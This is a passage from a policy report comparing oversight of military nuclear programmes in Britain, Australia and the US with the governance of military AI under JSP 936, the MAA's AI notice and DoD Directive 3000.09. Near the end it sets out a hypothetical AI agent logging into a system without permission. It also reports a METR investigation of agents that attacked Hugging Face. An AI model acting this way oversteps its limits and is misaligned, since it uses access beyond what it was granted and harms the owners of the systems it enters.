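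ONR's judgement therefore depends partly on the quality of the defence regulator. The arrangement resembles the Nimrod safety case, but here the defence regulator has the access and authority to examine the analysis properly. It may not have enough staff, however. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the prime minister commissioned to review nuclear regulation, called the regulator "under resourced" in an interim report.

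The public sees even less. Before ONR releases any information about the defence nuclear programme, it must send a draft to the ministry, which can propose redactions if it justifies them under security rules or freedom of information law. ONR publishes quarterly statements on serious incidents at licensed military sites, after warning ministers. But the ministry classifies the safety rating that its nuclear organisation receives from the Defence Safety Authority, and in about 2017 it stopped publishing the nuclear regulator's annual reports, citing national security. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of faults in the submarine fleet would help an enemy. But a single safety rating would reveal far less, and the ministry already publishes one for the Navy as a whole.

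### The plan to merge the British regulators

In November 2025 the taskforce recommended merging the defence regulator with ONR. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, described oversight as fragmented and duplicative. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the merger was meant to reduce duplication and make better use of resources. In the interim, the taskforce wanted ONR to lead by default on projects involving several regulators.

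Ministers agreed that the system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious", according to UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). In a press release, *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, the government promised to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) describes work on the lead regulator model, with the defence regulator as a partner. Defence secretary Wes Streeting has since told MPs that his ministry has begun carrying out the review's recommendations, according to UA.News' *MoD begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*.

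The main aim of a merger is speed, but it could also make military nuclear regulation more independent. The defence regulator's powers come from the defence secretary's charter, while ONR is a public corporation with statutory powers under the Energy Act 2013. A merged regulator would also employ people who could read the reactor analysis that ONR now accepts without checking. However, sites such as Barrow, where two regulators can now notice a problem, would have only one. A merger alone would not end the exemptions, so unless Parliament also changes the 1965 Act, ONR would oversee submarine reactors without being able to license them.

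### Australia's statutory regulator

The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act 2024 set up the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator before Australia had any nuclear-powered submarines of its own. Australia therefore had fewer existing arrangements to preserve.

In Australia, anyone who wants to carry out a regulated activity needs a licence, whether it involves a facility, a submarine or nuclear material. The Act and its regulations attach conditions to every licence. Only a "Commonwealth-related person" can apply, which broadly means the federal government and those who work for it. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator regards its system as similar to Britain's. That may be true in daily practice, but the legal basis is different. Britain exempts the state from licensing and imposes similar conditions through ministry policy, while Australia requires the state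 to hold a licence. An Australian minister would need Parliament's consent to abolish the conditions in the Act.

Critics of the Australian law objected to placing the regulator in the defence portfolio because the defence minister is responsible for acquiring the submarines and has an interest in their arriving on time. A different minister, such as the health minister, would have less reason to hurry. The defence minister also has a limited power to direct the regulator. The case for the defence portfolio is that the regulator must handle secret British and American reactor designs, and that Parliament made it legally separate from the navy and the defence department.

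This design has had little testing. The regulator has not yet refused a licence for an Australian submarine that the government urgently wants at sea. Such a refusal would be much better evidence of its independence than its statute. It must also build expertise in a country with no nuclear power stations. A formal arrangement with the British defence regulator should help, although a new regulator that learns from an older one may also overlook the same problems.

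### Naval Reactors

The US naval nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, has no outside safety regulator for its submarines. The Navy and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, run the programme jointly. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates radioactive waste management but not the safety of operating the submarines. The Department of Energy regulates safety at its own nuclear facilities, but not at those under the Director of Naval Reactors.

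The director is responsible for reactor safety and also sets and enforces the standards that protect workers, crews and the public. In British terms, the director is the design authority, senior duty holder and regulator.

Several rules protect the director from ordinary military pressures. Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed in 1982 and Congress later put into law, set an eight-year term, required technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and gave the director direct access to the energy secretary. Most senior officers change posts every few years and can leave before a bad decision has consequences, but a director with an eight-year term is more likely to still be in charge when they appear.

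This is the strongest example of the expert insider. The director knows the design, can see all the evidence and can order a change without persuading another organisation. The Navy could also lose access to foreign ports after a serious accident, so the programme has its own reasons to be careful.

But the system depends heavily on the quality of one person and the habits of one organisation. If the director had to choose between delaying a submarine and accepting a doubtful weld, no independent regulator would review the choice. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a good safety record comes from good engineering or from luck, and people misjudged the Nimrod's long record for this reason.

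### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Department of Energy is responsible for American nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, where contractors do much of the work. Since 1989 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, has examined the safety of these sites. It does not oversee Naval Reactors. According to the board's *DNFSB Board*, the president appoints its five members, who must be civilian experts in nuclear safety, with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same political party.

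The Board has no regulatory authority. The department can reject its recommendations but must respond publicly, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the Savannah River plant, which handles radioactive tritium, the Board required a yearly report on safety improvements there. The department missed the report due in April 2026, and the Board complained that month in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

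The Board can do little if the department is slow, as a dispute about earthquakes shows. At a laboratory about 1,000 feet underground in Nevada, scientists combine nuclear material with high explosives in experiments designed not to start a chain reaction. In 2024 the Board warned that nobody had evaluated whether the faults running through the laboratory could move. Its engineers feared that an earthquake might topple equipment onto an experiment and set off the explosives. The department replied that the NNSA was planning an investigation. At a scientific meeting in 2026, Board staff said that the department had taken no substantive action since, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026). A regulator with the power to withhold permission could have made the investigation a condition of further experiments.

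The Board also has too few members for a quorum, which requires three. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Press Releases* show that it first announced the loss of its quorum in October 2023. It regained a quorum but lost it again in early 2025. Thomas Summers left that October, and Patricia Lee became the only member, with a term that ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Lee's was still the only name on the Board's letterhead in July 2026. In a law for fiscal year 2020, Congress had made such shortages more likely by barring most members from serving past the end of their terms, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

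The Spokesman-Review, citing the same auditors, reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board can no longer issue formal recommendations and can offer only informal advice. That year ended in January 2026. The department never had to follow the Board's formal recommendations, but it did have to answer them publicly.

### The access dispute of 2026

On paper, few overseers of military activity have as strong a right of access as the Board. US law gives it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The energy secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their work.

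In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had no refusals to report for the previous six months. A year later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of 2026 and left others unanswered. It called these the most significant access problems in its history. The refusals included:

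- regular calls on which NNSA officials discuss safety problems with their sites
- weekly reports from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee
- schedules for the Nevada experiments
- the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

The Board also had to abandon some safety reviews. One covered the electrical testers used at Pantex, which must not send stray current into a nuclear weapon. The NNSA met the Board's staff twice, then suspended its help on 11 March while it considered whether the review fell within the Board's jurisdiction. A day earlier, senior department officials had issued a memorandum on dealing with the Board. By the Board's account, the officials claimed in it that the energy secretary could independently decide that the Board had no jurisdiction and then refuse it access.

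The department has some arguments on its side. Its sites contain buildings outside the Board's remit, and it described some meetings and reports as "pre-decisional", meaning that officials were still weighing their options. People may discuss problems less openly in front of an outsider. Some officials also argued that they did not have to answer certain requests while the Board had no quorum.

The Board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that the law lets the Board judge what it needs. The second point is the better reading of the words "as the Board considers necessary". The argument about unfinished decisions is also weak, because a safety adviser's advice is most useful before the department has decided. The department was rewriting its safety rules at the time, and the papers it had not supplied included a memorandum whose title referred to eliminating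 ALARA from all its directives and regulations. ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") is the radiation safety principle closest to Britain's ALARP.

A similar dispute began in 2018, when the department issued an order that sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, as Defense Daily reported. In 2021, Congress directed the two agencies to write down how they would work together, and they signed a memorandum of understanding in 2022. The Board now says that the department is ignoring parts of the memorandum. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Board still did not have full access to the Nevada site.

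### What protects independence in practice

| Body | Position | Source of authority | Can it stop unsafe work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | Inside the British defence ministry | Defence secretary's charter | Yes, but the defence secretary hears the final appeal |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Civilian public corporation | Act of Parliament | Yes, at licensed sites, but it cannot change weapon or submarine reactor designs |
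| Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator | Defence portfolio, separate from the navy | Act of Parliament | Yes, through licences |
| Naval Reactors | Part of the US Navy and Department of Energy | Executive order and statute | Yes, but it would be stopping its own work |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Independent US agency | Act of Congress | No |

The American Board has the most independence on paper but is the weakest of the five in practice. Between July 2025 and July 2026 it lost access that it had had for decades, although its statute did not change. A legal right to information is much less useful to an overseer that can only complain when officials ignore it. Secure terms for members did not protect the Board either, because a government can leave seats empty when the terms end. By contrast, Naval Reactors has a single post to fill, and the Navy cannot run its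 reactors for long without filling it.

Publication has served the Board better. Anyone can read which documents the department refused to provide and the reasons it gave, and such publicity gave Congress grounds to act after the 2018 dispute. The public might never hear of a similar dispute between the British defence regulator and the ministry.

Technical staff also matter more than the formal design suggests. The Board's engineers continued to inspect and write reports after it lost its quorum. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes continuing work on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. When government funding lapsed in fiscal year 2026, the NNSA sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors carried on with nuclear operations. The Board continued its oversight throughout (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). One practical advantage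 of an outside regulator is that it may still be working when the organisation's own supervisors are not. It is also a more credible place for workers to take a complaint. After workers made allegations about quality checks on weapon safety parts at Pantex, the Board investigated and identified 19 possible improvements.

An internal regulator is better placed than an external one to find a flaw in a secret reactor design and have it corrected before construction. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an external regulator, cannot do this for a British submarine, however independent it is. There is therefore a strong case for having both kinds of regulator, provided that the external one has enough experts with security clearance to question what the internal one reports.

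The most useful protection may be the power to withhold permission. The Australian regulator can refuse a licence if an applicant does not supply enough evidence, and the British defence regulator can leave a hold point in place. The operator then has a reason to share information quickly, because its project cannot proceed without permission. When the Energy Department withheld the documents on the Pantex testers, the Board's review stopped, but the department could continue its work.

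## Who regulates AI inside the British defence ministry

A British submarine reactor cannot start up until a regulator agrees, but no single regulator has that power over military AI. The Ministry of Defence divides regulation among several groups. Central officials set a policy for every project, a senior leader in each defence organisation oversees compliance, and existing safety regulators judge AI where it could cause an accident in their own field.

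### The policy

The ministry issued its AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), in November 2024. In 2026, *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, still treated it as the main British framework for responsible military AI. According to the copy in the AI policy database AGORA, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, the policy covers a wide range of systems, including software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, planning aids for commanders and language models used in human resources. It does not cover search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools.

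The policy also applies earlier in development than the EU's AI Act, since researchers must follow it however immature the technology is. But a team that finds a requirement impossible to meet may "tailor" it if someone assesses and manages the extra risk. By contrast, a unit that cannot comply with the Defence Safety Authority's regulations must ask for a waiver.

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) sets out five principles, which ministers first adopted in 2022:

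- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: people remain accountable for what the system does, and the ministry must identify who they are at every stage.
- Understanding: designers, operators and commanders must each understand the system well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: teams must look for unwanted bias in the data and the model, and reduce the harm it could cause.
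- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The ministry admits that the principle of understanding has limits. Engineers may know exactly how they trained a model and still be unable to explain one of its decisions, so the ministry relies on testing to show how well the system performs overall. The reliability principle applies only within a system's "operational design domain", the conditions engineers designed it for. For a drone's camera software, this might be daylight over open country. The ministry accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even under those conditions.

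### Who approves a project

Each team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and repeat it after any change that alters the risk. The team rates the risk by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a top official, or exceptionally ministers |
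| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

Projects that use AI in weapons, or in novel or contentious ways, merit "special attention". If the ethical risk of such a project is high enough, its team must refer it to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team.

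The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the planned safeguards work. Suppose a targeting aid often mistakes ambulances for army trucks. Its risk might be severe by itself but moderate if an operator checks every match, and the project could then go ahead without any senior official seeing it. If tired operators start to approve matches without looking, the risk becomes severe again, but the project keeps its lower-level approval. The ministry's Nimrod team made a similar mistake when it relied on analysis it had not properly checked to class the risk of a duct fire as "tolerable".

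An independent check on the safeguards would help. The ministry says large or ethically risky projects "should" have an independent ethics assurance mechanism, a weaker word than the "must" it uses elsewhere. The project's ethics manager may also hold another job in the same organisation if they can show enough competence and independence.

If a system is causing severe harm or presents a catastrophic risk, the people responsible must safely halt its development or use until they can manage the risk. They must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. JSP 936 gives no outside inspector the power to enforce these duties.

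The public cannot easily judge the ratings either, because outsiders can find out who approves a severe risk but not how a risk comes to be rated severe. Scientists at the ministry's defence laboratory, Dstl, designed the rating toolkit, which starts with a quick triage and matches the levels of approval, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The toolkit is the second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams, describes that part as unavailable to the general public, although this may change.

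### The 2026 handbook

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, whose job is to speed up the use of AI across defence, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* that sets out documents and procedures for applying the policy. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, it provides templates for "model cards", short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. "System cards" do the same for the whole system in its setting. A process map shows what evidence a team needs at each stage and who it should take problems to.

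A team that reuses a model from another project may not know which data its makers used or where it failed. With a good model card, the team could see, for example, that a vehicle detector had never been tested in snow. The handbook also treats assurance as a cycle that continues after deployment. Its legal and ethical part was still unfinished when Whittaker described it.

In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined how well JSP 936 works as a practical guide. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary of their report, they concluded that it is a sound foundation but still lacks methods, guidance and organisational capability. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including deciding how much evidence is enough. A card records the evidence a team has collected, but someone still has to judge whether it is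 adequate.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the RAISOs' first year, lists 17 organisations that have one, including the Army and the Oil and Pipelines Agency. The Defence Safety Authority also has a RAISO, for AI within its own organisation.

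A RAISO makes sure their organisation has suitable rules, training and ways to raise concerns. Every year the organisation sends the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a project moves from a laboratory to a fighting unit, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The RAISO must also be satisfied that any foreign AI meets British policy.

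The ministry calls the role of RAISOs "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". They do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring any particular one. They belong to the second of the three lines of defence, since they are senior leaders inside the organisations whose AI they oversee. A RAISO can ask whether a drone team has tested its software but may be unable to tell whether the tests were any good.

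The October 2025 report said the ministry's implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, while a few were not yet using AI. Every RAISO's statement named a shortage of qualified and experienced people as the biggest challenge. Some organisations lacked the expertise to be "intelligent customers", able to tell a supplier's good products from its bad ones.

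The report has limits as evidence. It summarises what the organisations said about themselves and concludes that their governance matches the amount of AI they use. It does not say how many projects were rated severe, refused or halted. It also urges the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version lists none.

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members include academics and critics of the ministry's approach, provides some outside scrutiny. It had met ten times by October 2025. The panel reviews draft policies and case studies, but its role is advisory.

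### The aviation regulator's notice

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has gone further than the general policy. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), notice MAA/RN/2025/04 of 10 October 2025, explains how to obtain approval for AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It replaced a 2024 notice on AI in safety-critical aircraft systems. The MAA's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), last updated in August 2026, still lists the 2025 notice and shows no successor. It also states that such notices are not regulatory requirements, so the 2025 notice is advice on how to satisfy the MAA's existing rules.

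**Evidence in the safety case.** The MAA treats AI like any other way of building a system, so the applicant must provide enough evidence of the right kind. But an ordinary program is easier to check than a trained model. Engineers break a broad requirement, such as keeping clear of other aircraft, into detailed ones, and an inspector can trace each to particular lines of code. An inspector can't do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training. The safety case must therefore include the risks that AI brings and state how uncertain any estimate of them is.

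If an aircraft needs full certification, the applicant should submit a formal "review item" explaining how they intend to assure the AI, and get the MAA's agreement. Makers of smaller drones that do not need certification should approach the MAA early. No finished standard covers this work, so the MAA suggests outside sources, including guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency and a University of York method for building a safety case for machine learning.

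The MAA recommends that early applications use models that stop learning before engineers install them, so that the model that flies is the same one that was tested. Its performance can still change as the world around it changes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use as adversaries adapt. The ministry requires staff to retest an updated model on both its old and its new behaviour and to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but lets them decide what rate is appropriate.

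Designers should limit how much depends on the AI, for example by adding a safety monitor, written as ordinary software, that overrides the AI if it goes outside set bounds.

An adaptive system, which keeps adjusting its behaviour in flight, would bring "significant certification challenges", because tests done before a change provide little evidence of how the system will behave afterwards. For drones, the MAA expects such a system to leave a gap in the evidence, which designers might have to compensate for with manual overrides, kill switches or restrictions on where it may fly.

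### Why testing is not enough

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft uses a learned component to spot other aircraft and steer away from them, and its safety case claims that the component fails less than once in 100,000 flying hours. The simplest way to prove this would be to fly the aircraft without a failure, but that would take an enormous amount of time.

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). At one failure per 100,000 hours, this chance falls to 5% when T = −ln(0.05) × 100,000, or about 299,600 hours. The testers therefore need about 300,000 failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the claimed limit. That would take one aircraft 34 years of continuous flying, or twenty aircraft about five years at eight hours a day each. A single failure would raise the required total to about 474,000 hours.

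Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test flights resemble real ones. Most flying hours involve no risk of collision and so barely test the component. If the aircraft meets another on a dangerous course once in every 100 hours, 300,000 hours provide only 3,000 real tests. If engineers retrain the model, the earlier hours tested a different model. In war, an enemy may look for the situations in which the model fails. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, warns that such conditions undermine assurance based on testing alone. Simulators can run millions of encounters, but the quality of the results depends on how closely the simulator matches real sensors, weather and pilots.

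A system's architecture can reduce the testing needed to support a safety claim. Suppose engineers add a conventional monitor that tracks the distance to other aircraft and forces a turn when one gets too close. About 3,000 failure-free hours would support a claim that the learned component fails less than once in 1,000 hours. About 300 staged encounters without a miss would support a claim that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of those failures. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one unhandled failure in 100,000 hours, with a hundredth of the flying time needed to show that rate directly.

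This arithmetic is valid only if the monitor tends to work when the AI fails. If both depend on the same camera, fog could blind them together, and the 300 encounters in clear weather would prove little. The guaranteed confidence in the combined figure also falls to about 90%, because either set of tests could have gone well by luck. Still, the MAA's advice to rely on architecture is sound, because it moves the hardest claim from the learned component, which engineers cannot inspect line by line, to the monitor, which is short enough that they can.

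Collision avoidance suits this approach unusually well because distance is easy to measure. No similarly simple program can determine whether a man carrying a long object is a soldier or a farmer. Designers can restrict a weapon to a set area and time, and JSP 936 recommends limits of this kind, but within them the weapon still relies on learned judgement to identify targets.

### Harms outside the safety regulators' remit

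A drone could pass all of these tests, fly safely, and still bomb the wrong house. The Defence Safety Authority regulates health, safety and environmental protection, so its inspectors look for accidental harm that defence activities cause to people and the environment. Many of the concerns critics raise about military AI involve other kinds of harm.

Unlawful targeting is the clearest example. State lawyers review whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully, but they do not supervise each software update afterwards. Escalation is even harder to fit into a safety case. If an intelligence tool wrongly indicates that a rival is preparing missiles, no one is hurt until leaders act on the error, and the tool's operators may be safe throughout.

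A general-purpose model that exceeds its instructions is hard to assign to any regulator. For example, a staff officer might ask an AI agent to find supply problems, and the agent might log into a system it had no permission to use. The Defence Safety Authority's regulators cover fields such as aviation, shipping and explosives, and an agent on an office network falls under none of them. The MAA's notice does not specifically aim to cover administrative or logistics software, although the MAA says the notice's principles may be useful there.

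Such a model also has no narrow set of operating conditions for a safety case to describe, because people use it for almost anything. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, found no well-established method for writing safety cases for them and noted that experts disagreed about how much assurance existing techniques provide. The problem is becoming urgent for the ministry, whose leaders promised in a June open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), to make frontier models available "as soon as possible across all classifications".

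JSP 936 also covers these wider harms. Its principles extend to the people a weapon targets, and the ministry warns that plausible but wrong output from a language model may lead operators into poor decisions. But enforcement is weaker than for accidents, where the ministry has a third line of defence with inspectors who can stop the work. For the other harms, its AI policy relies on the organisations that build and use the systems, and on senior officials who see only what those organisations send them.

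### What the ministry has told Parliament

An MP asked the ministry how much its regulators spent on AI and how many staff worked on it. The ministry replied that there were "no specific Defence regulations regarding AI", which it said mirrored the position in statute. It added that its regulators had no posts dedicated to AI but were doing preparatory work as part of their general work on new technology. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, gives no date for the answer. The answer may be several years old, because the question cites a government paper of March 2023 and the reply does not mention JSP 936.

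The staffing could well have changed since then. But JSP 936 is ministry policy and the MAA's notice is guidance, so neither is a specific AI regulation. There is also no general AI law to match, so the equivalence rule requires very little here, although the Defence Safety Authority could still write its own AI safety rules.

The June 2026 letter is mainly about speed. Its signatories, who included the defence secretary and the head of the armed forces, announced a taskforce to bring AI, including swarms of uncrewed systems, to the front line. They also promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI, to assess how AI changes the risks of deterrence, and to explore fast ways of evaluating models with the AI Security Institute, the government's civilian testing body. The letter does not mention the Defence Safety Authority.

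### Who would investigate a serious incident

Who investigates depends on the type of harm. If the uncrewed aircraft in the example hit a helicopter, the Defence Accident Investigation Branch would investigate, as it does for other accidents. Its investigators would need the model, its training data and its logs, which may belong to a supplier. The ministry advises teams to consider access to data and algorithms when they write contracts, but if a team forgot to do so, the investigators might be unable to get what they need.

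If a targeting system led a crew to kill civilians, the service police could investigate a suspected crime. They would look for a person who broke the law, and might find only an operator who reasonably trusted a flawed program. If an AI agent broke into another network and hurt nobody, JSP 936 would require staff to take the agent out of use until someone reviewed it "at the appropriate level". That reviewer could easily come from the organisation that had deployed the agent.

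JSP 936 makes no provision for an outsider to examine a military system and publish the findings, as the research organisation METR did with OpenAI's agents after they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, traced how some 700 of about 1,200 agents came to take part in the attack.

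### A dedicated regulator or a stronger third line

The ministry could close the gap by adding an AI regulator to the eight in the Defence Safety Authority. The defence secretary could widen the Authority's charter to cover unlawful or uncontrolled behaviour by AI, and let the new regulator withhold permission until a team had produced its evidence. Alternatively, the ministry could keep the present regulators and give them a shared group of AI specialists with the right to test any system and audit the risk ratings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) supports testing under either plan, because it argues that any form of oversight needs rigorous checks of how systems behave, based on expertise in AI research.

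The most serious objection to a new regulator is the shortage of experts. It would compete for the same few people as the projects it regulates. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, which presents research from two British institutes, reports that supply and demand for AI assurance in the sector are both limited, so the ministry could not simply buy the skills from contractors. A shared group would at least avoid eight regulators each recruiting its own specialists, and the AI Security Institute could lend some. The shortage also weakens the case for relying on the first two lines of defence, which need the same people. Money is also a constraint. Officials told the ethics panel that "Responsible AI is not free", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

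Commanders would also worry about delay. Ministers want to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries, and a regulator that took six months over each software update would defeat that aim. That is a good reason not to examine everything. A regulator could examine only weapons and projects whose risk is rated severe or critical before safeguards are applied, and agree in advance which updates need no new permission. The MAA has shown with its drone "sandbox" that a regulator can approve a trusted organisation's work quickly.

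A separate AI regulator could also duplicate existing work. AI is usually part of a ship, an aircraft or a headquarters system, and most of these already have someone responsible for their safety. If the MAA accepted a drone's flight software and an AI regulator rejected it, the team would not know whom to obey. The nuclear taskforce criticised overlaps of this kind. Naming a lead regulator for each system would avoid most of them. The MAA could decide on flight safety with advice from the specialists, who would lead on systems that no current regulator covers.

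A safety regulator could test targeting software without choosing targets or interpreting the law of war. This answers the more fundamental objection some officers would raise, that targeting is a matter for commanders, lawyers and ministers and that a safety inspector should have no role in it. If a program's makers claim it can recognise ambulances in 99% of cases, the regulator could check whether it does so at dusk, in smoke and after the latest update. Commanders and lawyers rely on such figures but have no practical way to verify them.

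A shared group with its own power to stop work looks like the better first step. It would need fewer people than a full regulator and would leave aviation safety with inspectors who understand aircraft. But it would still belong to a ministry whose leaders are pressing for speed, and its powers, like the Authority's, would depend on the defence secretary's charter.

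## Internal review and independent testing of AI in the US military

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has an approval process specifically for autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before full development starts and again before troops receive them. Congress set up a separate office to judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In 2025 and 2026 the department halved that office's staff, pressed for faster use of AI and had a dispute with a supplier that wanted its own limits.

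### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A missile sent against a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group.

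Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Nor do three kinds of autonomous weapon, all of which may attack only equipment:

- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

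The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. A planning program that recommends targets needs no senior review, even if the commander accepts almost every recommendation.

The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that the 2023 rewrite kept. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. A commander might exercise the required judgement before launch, by choosing the area and the time limit, and then leave the weapon to find its targets.

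### The two reviews

Three officials conduct each review, and all three must approve. If they don't, the department may not develop or field the weapon.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
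| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The controls, doctrine and training have been shown to support it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and effects | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Final legal review complete |

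Before development, the reviewers must also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop attacking or request more instructions from an operator.

Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so a laboratory can do much of the research before anyone needs approval. Fielding is defined more strictly and includes prototypes in operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon used in combat an experiment.

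A weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. For example, a drone approved for attacking radars in a desert would probably need new approval to attack vehicles in a city. It is harder to tell whether a software update requires a new review. The service that owns the weapon must submit it for review, and a working group of officials gives advice on whether a review is necessary, but only if someone asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the Defense Department to clarify who is responsible for that decision.

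Unlike Britain's defence safety inspectors, the reviews cover "unintended engagements", which the directive aims to prevent. The term means force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. An autonomous drone that bombs the wrong house falls within this definition even if the aircraft has no flight fault.

But the standard is looser than Britain's ALARP test. Reviewers must see that the department has reduced unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but need not ask whether it could reasonably reduce them further. The three officials therefore have wide discretion over what is acceptable. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked the department how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary might trick weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians.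 He also asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026).

### The waiver and the missing record

When the military need is urgent, any of the reviewers may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so an urgently needed weapon should still go through both.

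Outsiders know very little about how often the department has used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or the department had granted waivers. Shortly after the 2023 rewrite, an official told campaigners he could not comment on individual weapons.

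A review requirement can work even if no one goes through the review, because engineers may keep an operator in charge of target selection to avoid a long process. But there would also be no reviews if the services interpreted the exemptions broadly. Congress has since required yearly reports on approvals and waivers until 2029, so some legislators may know which explanation is right.

### Whether the directive is still in force

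On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. It is unclear whether it met the 3 September deadline. The department must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days of making it, so they could learn of a new version before the public does.

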